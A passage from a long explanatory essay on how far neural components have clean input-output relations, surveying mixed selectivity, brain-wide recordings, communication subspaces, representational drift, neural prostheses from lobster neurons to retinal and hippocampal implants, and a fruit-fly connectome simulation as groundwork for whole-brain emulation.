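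The equation also applies Simon's idea of near-decomposability. A cell may depend on thousands of others, but the equation includes them only as a single sum, much as one thermometer reading could represent a whole room in Simon's example.

An unweighted sum is too simple a description of the normalisation pool, however. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a normalisation model to the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images. The model worked best when features with similar orientations had more weight in the pool. It predicted responses better than a filter followed by a fixed curve, but not as well as the best deep networks. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* found that the size, tuning and timing of normalisation differ between layers of V1. The same form of equation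 may therefore apply widely, but researchers still have to measure the pool for each kind of cell.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, offers some of the strongest evidence against specialised cells. Many neurons there have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of variables. For example, a cell might fire for a particular picture only if it was the second one shown and the animal has to recall it later.

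Such cells can make the next stage's job easier. Suppose that a downstream neuron can only add up weighted inputs, and has to compute the exclusive-or of A and B. No weighting of A and B alone gives the right answer in all four cases. If another neuron supplies the product A × B, the downstream neuron can use:

A + B − 2 × (A × B)

This gives 0 when A and B are both 0 or both 1, and 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

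In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in order and later had to recognise or reproduce the sequence, across 24 conditions. The population's responses varied in so many independent ways that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could have split the conditions into nearly any two groups. When the monkeys made mistakes, the responses varied in fewer independent ways, although the pictures could still be identified from the activity. This result links mixed selectivity to good performance, but it doesn't show that the loss of variety caused the mistakes.

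It is less clear how common strongly mixed cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. In monkeys comparing numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found mixed neurons alongside neurons that responded only to number, order or the decision. The population represented the final decision, "same" or "different", in a few dimensions that didn't depend on which numbers the monkey had seen.

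A mixed neuron can be legible on its own, since "A and B" is a short description. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. Ten on/off variables have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so someone who understands one cell may still know little about its neighbours. Mixing also means that removing one cell could slightly affect many functions.

### One task across the whole mouse brain

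Researchers usually record from regions where they already expect to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories sharing the same equipment and task, tried to avoid this bias by placing probes on a grid. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The probes covered 279 brain areas and detected 621,733 units, some of which combined the spikes of several neurons. Strict tests left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them from 201 regions.

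A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one produced a burst of noise and a delay. The patch was sometimes faint or absent, but for long runs of trials it was four times as likely to be on one side as the other, so a mouse could do better than chance by guessing the more likely side.

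| Variable | Time examined | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, with early responses mainly in visual areas |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, in cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms afterwards | Nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before movement to 1 second after it began | Decodable in 163 of 201 regions |

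The percentages for the patch and the choice come from a test that compares trials differing in only one variable. This control matters because mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, so a decoder could guess the side of the patch with about the same accuracy from a region that signaled the choice perfectly but carried no visual information.

Visual signals followed a familiar route, reaching the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and V1 after about 42. Parts of the midbrain and hindbrain responded only after 100 to 120 milliseconds. This pattern fits the idea of specialised regions reasonably well. The choice signals fit it less well, because some of the strongest appeared in the hindbrain, which many studies of decisions had ignored.

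The spread of reward signals is harder to interpret because mice lick when they get water. Activity across many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in time with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reward from those of the movements needed to drink it. Other work suggests that movement affects activity in most of the brain. In 2019, Simon Musall and colleagues found that movements the task didn't require, such as fidgeting, explained much of the trial-to-trial variation in activity across the top of the mouse cortex. Movement may therefore be a hidden input to neurons in the visual cortex and account for some of their apparent noise.

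But a widespread signal may be weak. A decoder that combines dozens of neurons over hundreds of trials can find a signal that has little effect on any one of them. The response to reward explained more of the neurons' activity than any other variable in the team's model, yet on average it accounted for under 1% of the variance. Most of the activity had no detectable relation to the task.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems support a given behaviour. Recordings alone can't establish this, because they don't show which of the active regions the mouse needed for the behaviour.

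### Narrow channels between areas

Even if every neuron carries a mixture of signals, two areas may exchange only a few of them. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, both send fibres to the next area, and every cell there responds to the sum of their spikes. If both neurons fire one extra spike, the input to the next area rises by 2. If a fires two more and b fires two fewer, the input does not change. Neither neuron is specialised, but the connection transmits only the sum of their activity, not the difference.

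Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, found such an arrangement in macaques between V1 and V2, the next visual area. They showed the same image repeatedly and studied how the two areas' responses fluctuated together. V2's fluctuations followed only a few patterns of V1 activity, and these were not V1's largest. The team called this set of patterns a communication subspace.

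In *Inter-area communication in the brain*, the thesis behind this work, Semedo (2018) used the activity of one group of V1 neurons to predict that of either V2 neurons or a second group of V1 neurons, matched to the V2 group in number and firing rate. The analysis limited the prediction to one dimension of V1 activity, then two, and so on, until adding more no longer improved it. Predicting V2 took 2.2 dimensions on average and predicting the other V1 neurons took 3.5, although the predictions were about equally accurate.

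The recorded V1 neurons explained only about 15% of V2's fluctuations. The rest isn't necessarily noise in V2, because unrecorded inputs could also account for it. When Semedo simulated a target population with no noise and recorded only 100 of its 5,000 inputs, the model explained just 11% of the target's fluctuations. The recordings therefore don't put a firm limit on how clean the input-output relations of V2 neurons could be.

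The figure of 2.2 dimensions describes fluctuations around the average response to one image, in samples of 15 to 31 V2 neurons. A larger sample might reveal more dimensions, and different images certainly change V2's activity in more than two ways, so the figure doesn't mean that V2 receives only about two numbers about the world. The basic pattern held for natural images, and between V1 and V4, another visual area, in alert monkeys.

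According to the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), Byron Yu, who helped lead the work, suggests that V1 could have a different subspace for each area it sends signals to. V1 could then send information about colour to one area and about movement to another, even if the same neurons carried both. Some evidence from other brain regions suggests that shared activity matters for behaviour. In *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns*, activity shared between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex predicted what animals did in a memory task, while activity confined to either region did not.

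This is a good reply to the argument from mixed selectivity, because an interface in Haugeland's sense could consist of a few directions in a population's activity, with no neuron or fibre reserved for any of them. But two areas can also fluctuate together because both respond to the animal's movements or alertness. To show that a subspace carries signals from V1 to V2, an experimenter would have to change V1's activity along it, then by the same amount in another direction, and check that V2 responds only to the first change. Researchers now look for similar subspaces in artificial networks.

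### Cells that change what they respond to

Descriptions of single neurons can also go out of date. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice as they ran through a T-shaped maze. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, neurons gradually changed which part of the maze they preferred, even though the mice already performed almost perfectly. Researchers call this change representational drift. A decoder fitted to one day's activity did progressively worse on later days.

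The size of representational drift is in dispute. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* notes that it varies widely between brain areas and kinds of stimulus, and *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* notes that some neurons stay stable for days while others change quickly. Part of the measured drift may come from behaviour. If a mouse looks at a picture differently on a later day, a neuron's response to the picture can change even if the neuron still responds in the same way to the light reaching the eye.

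The cause of drift is also uncertain. If synapses changed at random, a neuron's tuning would typically move about four times as far in 16 days as in one day, whereas if experience pushed it steadily in one direction, it would move 16 times as far. The evidence on experience is mixed. Smelling an odour every day halves the rate of drift for that odour in the olfactory cortex, but experience seems to destabilise some cells in the hippocampus. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that responses can drift without any change in synapses.

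Behaviour could stay stable if the changes in different neurons cancelled out, just as differences between conductances can cancel out in crabs. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reports evidence that some low-dimensional patterns related to behaviour persist while individual cells change. Alternatively, downstream cells may keep adjusting to the drift. The failure of a fixed decoder doesn't show which explanation is right, because the brain may weight the neurons differently.

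A neuron's current tuning is another slow hidden state, like its gene expression, that a long-running emulation might have to update.

### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

A decoder can show that a region's activity contains information, but the brain may not use that information there. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Activity in the parietal area LIP closely tracked the developing decision, yet silencing LIP had almost no effect on the monkeys' judgements. Silencing MT, an area that responds to visual motion, severely impaired them.

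That didn't prove LIP was irrelevant either. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues silenced it on one side of the brain in four monkeys, which clearly biased their decisions. The biases faded within a session while the tissue was still inactive, and shrank over repeated sessions, which suggests that other areas took over. An experimenter who averaged over a long session could have missed the effect, just as someone studying von Neumann's triplicated parts could conclude that one copy did nothing.

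Damage can mislead in the opposite direction by disturbing regions that are still intact. After a stroke on one side of the cerebral cortex, for example, activity often drops in the opposite side of the cerebellum because that side has lost its usual input. The patient's symptoms may then reflect changes in both places.

In 2015 Risa Kawai and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice with a precise delay, then removed their motor cortex. After recovering from surgery, the rats performed the skill as well as before. But when Timothy Otchy and colleagues briefly silenced the motor cortex of trained rats with a drug, performance collapsed. The sudden loss of input had probably disrupted other regions that could produce the skill once they had time to adjust. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never mastered the timing, so the region did have a role in learning the skill.

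## Replacing neural parts with devices

Removing a part of the brain can show that an ability depends on it, at least until other regions adjust. Replacing the part with a device tests its input-output relation more directly. The device receives only the inputs its designers chose and follows only the rule they gave it. If the lost function returns, those inputs and that rule were enough for that function, whatever else the original tissue did. Such a replacement is a modest, real version of the thought experiment in which chips replace someone's neurons.

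When a device successfully replaces a neural part, this shows only that the device's input-output rule works in the conditions tested. An OR gate can likewise replace an AND gate as long as its two inputs match. Serruya (2017), in *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, describes researchers who linked motor tissue from a lamprey, a jawless fish, to a small robot. They derived equations relating the tissue's inputs to its outputs, and could then replace the tissue with hardware that solved the equations. Serruya warns that such equations may fit the training conditions too closely and miss other things the tissue can do. A failed replacement is also ambiguous, because the electrodes may be at fault rather than the rule.

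### Electronic neurons in a lobster

The simplest replacement is of a single neuron. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, worked on the circuit that drives the pyloric rhythm in the spiny lobster. They replaced the AB neuron, part of the pacemaker, with an electronic circuit and connected it to the two PD neurons. A press release from UCSD (1999), the team's university, puts the cost of the parts at $7.50 and explains that the circuit tracked three variables, where a detailed biological description would have hundreds. In a later version, the three equations were:

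dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the voltage, y a fast current and z a slow one, and the other letters are constants. z changes slowly because μ is only about 0.002. It builds up while the cell fires a burst of spikes, stops the burst, and then fades until another burst can start. To imitate the natural electrical synapse, the experimenters injected a current into the living cell, proportional to the voltage difference between the cell and the circuit, and an opposite current into the circuit.

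Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, report that the remaining living neurons oscillated irregularly on their own, producing signals the stomach muscles couldn't have used. The electronic neuron restored the normal rhythm. In a follow-up, Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, coupled a four-variable electronic neuron to a living PD neuron. Their bursts lined up, but their individual spikes did not. The team had adjusted the shape of the electronic signal to suit the living neuron, so some of the match came from measuring that particular cell.

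Three variables were therefore enough to restore the rhythm, which supports Hanson's view that a neuron can be described much more simply as a signal processor. But this was a fairly easy test. In the simulations by Prinz and colleagues, one in five combinations of realistic cells and synapses fired in the right order, so a roughly suitable replacement had a good chance of working. Pinto and colleagues also note that another group had earlier replaced the LP, PD or PY neuron with a far more detailed computer model, with eight kinds of ion channel, and reproduced many aspects of the rhythm. If a simple model and a detailed one both pass, we can't tell from the test which is closer to the real cell. Heating the hybrid circuit or changing its neuromodulators would be a harder test, as heat was for the crabs' ganglia.

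### Neurons on a chip

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed chips whose transistors imitate individual ion channels in mammalian neurons. They injected a complicated current into a rat hippocampal neuron and a neuron from the part of the rat brainstem that controls breathing, and recorded each cell's voltage. They used less than a second of each recording to estimate the settings for the chip's equations, then predicted how each cell would respond to new currents.

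Across 60 currents, the predicted voltage matched the recorded voltage by 94% to 97%. The spikes matched much less well. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the examples given scored 29% and 43% for the hippocampal neuron, and 56% and 71% for the breathing neuron.

Both results can be true because the voltage score is 100% minus the typical error, expressed as a percentage of the voltage's full range. If a cell fires ten spikes a second, each a triangle one millisecond wide, a model that gets the voltage between spikes exactly right but misses every spike still scores about 94%, because the large errors occupy only 1% of the time. Other neurons receive the spikes, so the lower scores are a better guide to whether the chip could replace the cell. Some of the mismatch may come from the cell's own noise, as Mainen and Sejnowski's recordings would suggest, particularly when the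 current is steady.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues compared their chips' equations with recordings but did not wire the chips into a living circuit. They injected current at the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. They propose adding a second electronic compartment for dendrites. They hope such chips could eventually treat heart failure by restoring the link between breathing and heartbeat.

An electronic neuron that exchanges only voltages is open to Godfrey-Smith's objection that real neurons also respond to chemicals. In *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built artificial neurons that respond to surrounding chemicals in a way consistent with neuromodulation, and connected one to a living cell. These devices still have far fewer kinds of input and output than Cao lists for a real neuron.

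### Cochlear implants

Cochlear implants, which Hanson used as an example, replace thousands of cells at once. In a healthy inner ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into signals for some 30,000 nerve fibres. High notes mostly affect hair cells near the entrance of the spiral-shaped cochlea, and low notes affect those near the far end. An implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the nerve fibres directly. Most implants work roughly like this:

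1. A microphone picks up the sound.
2. A bank of filters splits the sound into between 12 and 22 frequency bands, usually one for each electrode.
3. A processor extracts the envelope of each band, meaning its slowly changing strength, and discards the fast vibrations inside the envelope.
4. The processor compresses each envelope to fit between the weakest current the patient can hear and the strongest that is comfortable.
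5. Each electrode delivers brief pulses at a steady rate, often around 1,000 a second, and the size of the pulses follows the envelope. The electrodes take turns so that their currents don't combine. Low-frequency bands go to the electrodes deepest in the cochlea.

A 1,000 Hz tone that swells four times a second produces pulses that swell at the same rate. A tone of 1,060 Hz, one semitone higher, may fall in the same frequency band and produce nearly the same pulses.

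In a quiet room, the envelopes of a few frequency bands, meaning the slow changes in loudness within each band, carry most of what a listener needs to understand speech. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues replaced the sound in each band with noise that followed the band's envelope. People with normal hearing still recognised speech well with as few as three bands. A 2020 review by Isabelle Boisvert and colleagues found that adults recognised an average of 8% of single-syllable words before receiving a cochlear implant and 54% afterwards. Sentences are usually easier because the context helps.

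Background noise causes much more trouble. People with normal hearing can follow half of a set of simple sentences when the voice is a few decibels quieter than a steady noise, while implant users typically need the voice to be several decibels louder than the noise. In 2001 Lendra Friesen and colleagues found that implant users stopped improving beyond about eight electrodes, probably because current spreads through the cochlea and neighbouring electrodes stimulate many of the same fibres.

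Music is harder still for implant users. In 2009 Robert Kang and colleagues asked them to identify familiar tunes, played without their rhythm, from a list of 12. They got about 25% right, compared with 88% for people with normal hearing and 8% for guessing. The low score is as expected from the example of the two tones, since a tune depends on small differences in pitch.

A handful of envelopes is therefore a good short description of what the ear needs to deliver for speech in quiet, but a poor one for melody. The implant's success shows that the rest of the hearing system can recognise words from little more than envelopes, but not that the healthy ear works by sending them.

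### Retinal implants

The best recent results in artificial vision come from the PRIMA implant, which replaces light-sensitive cells in people with advanced macular degeneration, a disease that destroys the centre of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it as near-infrared light onto a chip under the retina. The chip is 2 millimetres across and has 378 pixels. Each pixel turns the light into a current that stimulates nearby bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells.

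Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested the system in 38 people. Of the 32 they could examine after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before the operation. The average gain with the glasses was 24.5 letters. Without them, the participants' vision was unchanged.

The most informative measurement for input-output relations is how well people saw when the researchers projected test shapes directly onto the chip, with no zoom. Eye doctors often express acuity as logMAR, the logarithm of the finest visible detail in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Each of the chip's pixels is 100 micrometres wide and covers about 21 minutes of arc:

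log₁₀(21) = 1.32

The participants' average acuity was also 1.32, so on average the surviving retina and the brain used nearly all the detail that the pixels could supply. The gains on the eye chart were larger because people could enlarge the camera's picture up to twelve times. Enlarging it fourfold, for example, improves logMAR by log₁₀(4), or 0.6, which is worth 30 letters on the chart.

Where a device connects makes a large difference. An earlier implant, Argus II, stimulated ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. It also stimulated passing fibres from distant cells, which distorted the map of the visual scene, and the best acuity reported with it was 1.8 logMAR. PRIMA connects one stage earlier, which leaves more of the retina's own processing in place. Holz and colleagues cite this as an advantage, along with PRIMA's finer pixels. But when a device replaces less of the retina,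 we can learn less from its success about the processing that follows.

The trial had no comparison group, and the implant's manufacturer analysed the data. Answers to a questionnaire about everyday life showed no change in behaviour, though the study was too small to detect one reliably. Even so, 27 of the 32 people could read letters, numbers or words at home with the device. These results are good evidence that the bipolar cells are a usable interface, but reading enlarged letters needs only a small part of what natural central vision provides.

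### A learning circuit in anaesthetised rats

Deeper in the brain, a replacement may have to learn as well as transmit. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the tone, and this learning depends on the cerebellum. Signals from the tone and the puff reach the cerebellum's Purkinje cells by different routes. These cells normally inhibit the cerebellum's output neurons. Each pairing weakens the synapses that carry the tone signal, so the Purkinje cells reduce their firing sooner after the tone, which allows the output neurons to trigger a blink.

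Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, built a chip that reduced this circuit to one artificial synapse. Electrodes in the rat's brain detected the signals for the tone and the puff, which came 300 milliseconds after the tone began. The chip weakened the synapse when the tone came with a puff and strengthened it when the tone came alone. Once the synapse was weak enough, the chip responded to each tone by stimulating the nerve cells that close the eyelid.

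| Rat | First learned blink | Blinks late in training | Average delay after tone | Tones detected | Puffs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Trial 53 | 45% of trials | 313 ms | 71% | 93% |
| 20 | Trial 56 | 23% of trials | 342 ms | 40% | 29% |
| 21 | Trial 17 | 50% of trials | 169 ms | 55% | 43% |

The rats differed mainly because the electrodes picked up the signals better in some than in others. If the chip's detections of tone and puff were independent, it would have registered both in about 66% of trials in rat 15 but only 12% in rat 20. In rat 21, the chip registered false puffs almost once a second, which made it learn too quickly. When the tone later came without the puff, rats 15 and 20 stopped blinking at it, but rat 21 still blinked in 10% of trials near the end.

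Anaesthesia made the chip's effect unusually easy to isolate, because anaesthetised rats don't produce learned blinks on their own. Hogri and colleagues also found no sign that changes in the brain had made the signals easier to detect. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, used anaesthesia the same way and also showed that a rat with a cerebellar substitute could acquire, retain and lose the response.

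One adjustable synapse was enough to produce and reverse this kind of learning. But its designers set it to learn in about 60 trials, whereas a normal rat needs 300 to 500. They also made use of accidental electrical interference from stimulating the eyelid, which hid the puff from the chip for 150 milliseconds. This substituted for the inhibitory connection that blocks the puff signal once a real animal has learned. Because the interference lacked that connection's built-in delay, the chip reproduced the learning but not its normal timing. The chip's blinks tended to start when the puff arrived, whereas a normal rat starts blinking 100 to 200 milliseconds earlier and has its eye closed in time.

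### The hippocampal prosthesis

Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues have spent many years on a more ambitious target, the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. Within it, the region CA3 sends signals to the region CA1. The team's model predicts when CA1 neurons will fire from the recent spikes of several CA3 neurons, without any information about what the person is looking at. For each CA1 neuron:

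w = u + a + ε, and the neuron fires when w ≥ θ

The input term u adds up the effects of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, ε is noise and θ is the threshold. Importantly, u also includes the effects of pairs of spikes. If the threshold is 1 and two CA3 spikes contribute 0.4 each, the total is 0.8 and the neuron stays silent. But if spikes that arrive close together add another 0.3, w reaches 1.1 and the neuron fires. The rule is short, but researchers have to fit its many weights to each individual, so its form is easier to follow than the fitted result.

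In the experiment closest to real replacement, researchers trained rats on a memory task and then used chemicals to disrupt the connection from CA3 to CA1. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that the rats succeeded under 50% of the time without the device and over 90% of the time when it recorded from CA3 and stimulated CA1 with the predicted spikes. This is good evidence that the predicted spikes carried what the rats needed for that task. But the rats had already learned the task, and as Hogri and colleagues point out, experiments with such devices had not shown that an animal could learn something new through them.

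In the human tests, by contrast, the patients still had a working connection. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes tests on people who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their epilepsy. The patients saw an image on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. While they studied the image, the model calculated which CA1 spikes should follow from their CA3 activity, and the electrodes delivered pulses in that pattern. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports an improvement of 35 to 37% over baseline. If that is a relative gain, a patient who got 50% right would rise to about 68%.

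The pattern of the pulses seems to have mattered, because random stimulation left memory the same or made it worse. This control was useful because direct stimulation of the hippocampus often impairs memory. But Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that only eight patients had received stimulation driven by this model, and that nobody had established whether the effect holds for larger groups and other tasks.

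In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) took a second approach and tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of thing. They recorded neural activity in 14 patients looking at images of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and calculated a fixed pattern of pulses for each category in each patient. They then delivered a pattern while the patient looked at a new image, and tested recognition 15 to 75 minutes later.

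| Pattern delivered | Comparisons | Memory improved | Memory worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the same category as the image | 67 | 9 | 5 |
| For a different category | 67 | 7 | 9 |

Each comparison covers one patient and one category, and the table counts only statistically significant changes. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of every 67 comparisons would count as changes by chance, so the stimulation probably had some effect. The evidence that the patterns carried the intended content is much weaker, because the difference between the two rows could easily be chance. Each patient had only six or seven images per category with the matching pattern, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10%, so the study would usually have missed a real effect.

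Nearly all the improvements occurred in patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six patients improved in at least one category, while none of the four with intact memory and stimulation on both sides did. This may be because people with poor memory have more room to improve. The patterns were also uncertain. In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a model predicted the category from spikes recorded in CA3 and CA1 with average scores of 0.29 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

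Helping an intact hippocampus is weaker evidence than replacing one because the tissue can still perform most of the function itself. Suppose a patient remembers 60% of the images alone and 80% with stimulation. The pulses might carry an accurate copy of the memory signal, or they might make CA1 more responsive at the right moment and leave the rest to the patient's own neurons. The device used by Roeder and colleagues could stimulate at most 16 channels, in a region with millions of neurons, which makes a complete copy implausible. If the natural connection were gone, everything the patient remembered by that route would have to pass through the device, and making CA1 more responsive would not be enough. The team's paper, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus and not only bypass damage.

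### How much of the work does the brain do?

Even a device that completely replaces a neural part may work without reproducing the part's input-output relation well, because the brain can learn to interpret crude but consistent signals. Roeder explains in Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most brain interfaces have relied on the brain to work out the device's signals, while the hippocampal project tries to match what the brain already does.

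Learning plays a large part in hearing with a cochlear implant. The electrodes don't reach the far end of the cochlea, so they often deliver each frequency band to fibres that normally carry higher notes. In 1999 Stuart Rosen and colleagues simulated this for people with normal hearing, using four bands. Listeners recognised 64% of the words in sentences when the bands were in the right place, but only 1% when the researchers shifted them upwards as a shallow implant would. After nine 20-minute training sessions, they recognised 30% of the words in the shifted speech. The signal was as distorted as before, so the whole gain came from learning. Someone who tested the listeners only after training would have greatly underestimated the mismatch.

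Real implant users also tend to improve most over the first few months. With PRIMA, the average gain rose from 16 letters after six months to 24.5 after a year, and the share of people who gained at least ten letters rose from 20 of 35 to 26 of 32. The reason is harder to identify, because people may have become better at using the zoom as well as at interpreting the signals.

But learning doesn't explain everything. In the review by Boisvert and colleagues, 82% of adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak gained at least 15 percentage points in speech tests, compared with 53% of those deaf since before they could speak. If an implant's signals had nothing in common with natural ones, years of earlier hearing would probably help much less. The implant seems to preserve enough of the original relation for the brain to reuse what it learned from natural sound, with practice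 making up for some of the differences.

The confound is weaker for some of the other devices, because the anaesthetised rats had little opportunity to adapt and the epilepsy patients kept their electrodes only briefly. It can still affect small circuits. In Prinz and Marder's *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, adding an extra model neuron slowed the lobster's pyloric rhythm, and the living neurons responded by speeding up their own rhythm.

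Experimenters can separate the two explanations by testing a device as soon as they switch it on, and by comparing it with a scrambled version after the same amount of training. If the scrambled version works just as well, the brain needed a consistent signal but not the original one.

### Why most working devices are at the edge

The most helpful devices replace sensory cells at the edge of the nervous system, possibly because neural components there have cleaner input-output relations. An ear or a retina has an orderly layout and a fairly fixed function, while a region such as the hippocampus receives a mixture of signals that depends on what the animal has learned.

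Another possible reason is that engineers know the inputs. They can measure sound and light, and a patient can report what a pulse sounds or looks like. Nobody can specify the correct signal for the memory of a particular face this way, so designers have to copy it from recordings of a few neurons. A device at the edge of the nervous system can also rely on the rest of the brain to interpret a poor signal.

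How well an implant works doesn't seem to depend only on how deep in the auditory pathway it sits. Some deaf people have no usable hearing nerve and instead receive an implant on the brainstem, at the first relay for sound. Vittorio Colletti and Shannon reported in 2005 that patients who had lost the nerve to tumours recognised about 10% of speech by sound alone on average, while patients who had lost it for other reasons averaged about 59%. Both groups had electrodes in the same place, so the difference probably reflects damage from the tumours or from the surgery to remove them. A poor result deep in the brain may therefore reflect the state of the tissue as much as how clean its input-output relations were when it was healthy.

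## Whole-brain models built from wiring diagrams, and what emulation needs

A patient with an implant still has a living brain that can adapt to the device's errors. Whole-brain emulation would replace every part at once, leaving no living tissue to compensate for a poor copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for the idea, written after an Oxford workshop. The participants included Hanson and Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist now at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation.

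In the roadmap's terms, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. To emulate a brain, researchers would scan its structure, list its parts and connections in a database, and use local rules to compute how each part changes from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a piece of cortex is wired the way it is.

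### Scale separation

A system has scale separation if someone can predict what happens at one scale without tracking the detail beneath it. Physicists can calculate how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom. Similarly, Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* points out that a Nintendo emulator has to reproduce the console's operations on bits but not the quality of its silicon. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones.

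Scale separation concerns levels, such as a room's temperature and the air molecules in it, whereas Simon's near-decomposability concerns parts that sit side by side, such as the rooms of a building. Emulation is practical only if the brain has a scale-separated level that a computer can simulate, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that proving no such level exists would show that emulation is infeasible. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. That is a reason to model the brain in more detail than the average activity of large groups of neurons, but it doesn't rule out modeling at the level of single neurons.

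The roadmap lists eleven possible levels, including these:

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity |
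| 10 | Positions of single molecules |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought it might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. This is weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on emulation probably think it feasible. In MIRI's *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene doubted that anyone would have to map every protein in a brain, but he expected researchers to study the proteins thoroughly in representative tissue samples, to learn how what a scanner can measure relates to the numbers a model needs.

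### One rule for every neuron in a fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried a very simple version of level 4. They simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly, using a connectome with about 50 million synapses. Every neuron was the same leaky integrate-and-fire cell:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

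Here v is the cell's voltage in millivolts, g is the input from other cells, and time is in milliseconds. Without input, v drifts back to −52. The cell fires when v reaches −45. When a neuron fires, g in each cell it contacts rises by 0.275 times the number of synapses between them, or falls by that amount if the neuron is inhibitory. With 100 excitatory synapses, g rises by 27.5, but it fades so quickly that v rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 needed to fire. Two such neurons firing together would make the cell fire.

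Shiu and colleagues took the neurons' properties from earlier work on flies and the signs of the connections from an automatic prediction of each neuron's transmitter. They adjusted only one parameter, the strength per synapse, which they set to 0.275.

They then switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis). With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded robustly in only 1 of 100 runs.

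In a harder test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions:

| Model's prediction | Real fly extended its proboscis | Real fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 | 1 |
| No extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 95% of these cell types, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 87%. Better evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension did so, while 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that did. Across all 164 tested predictions, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

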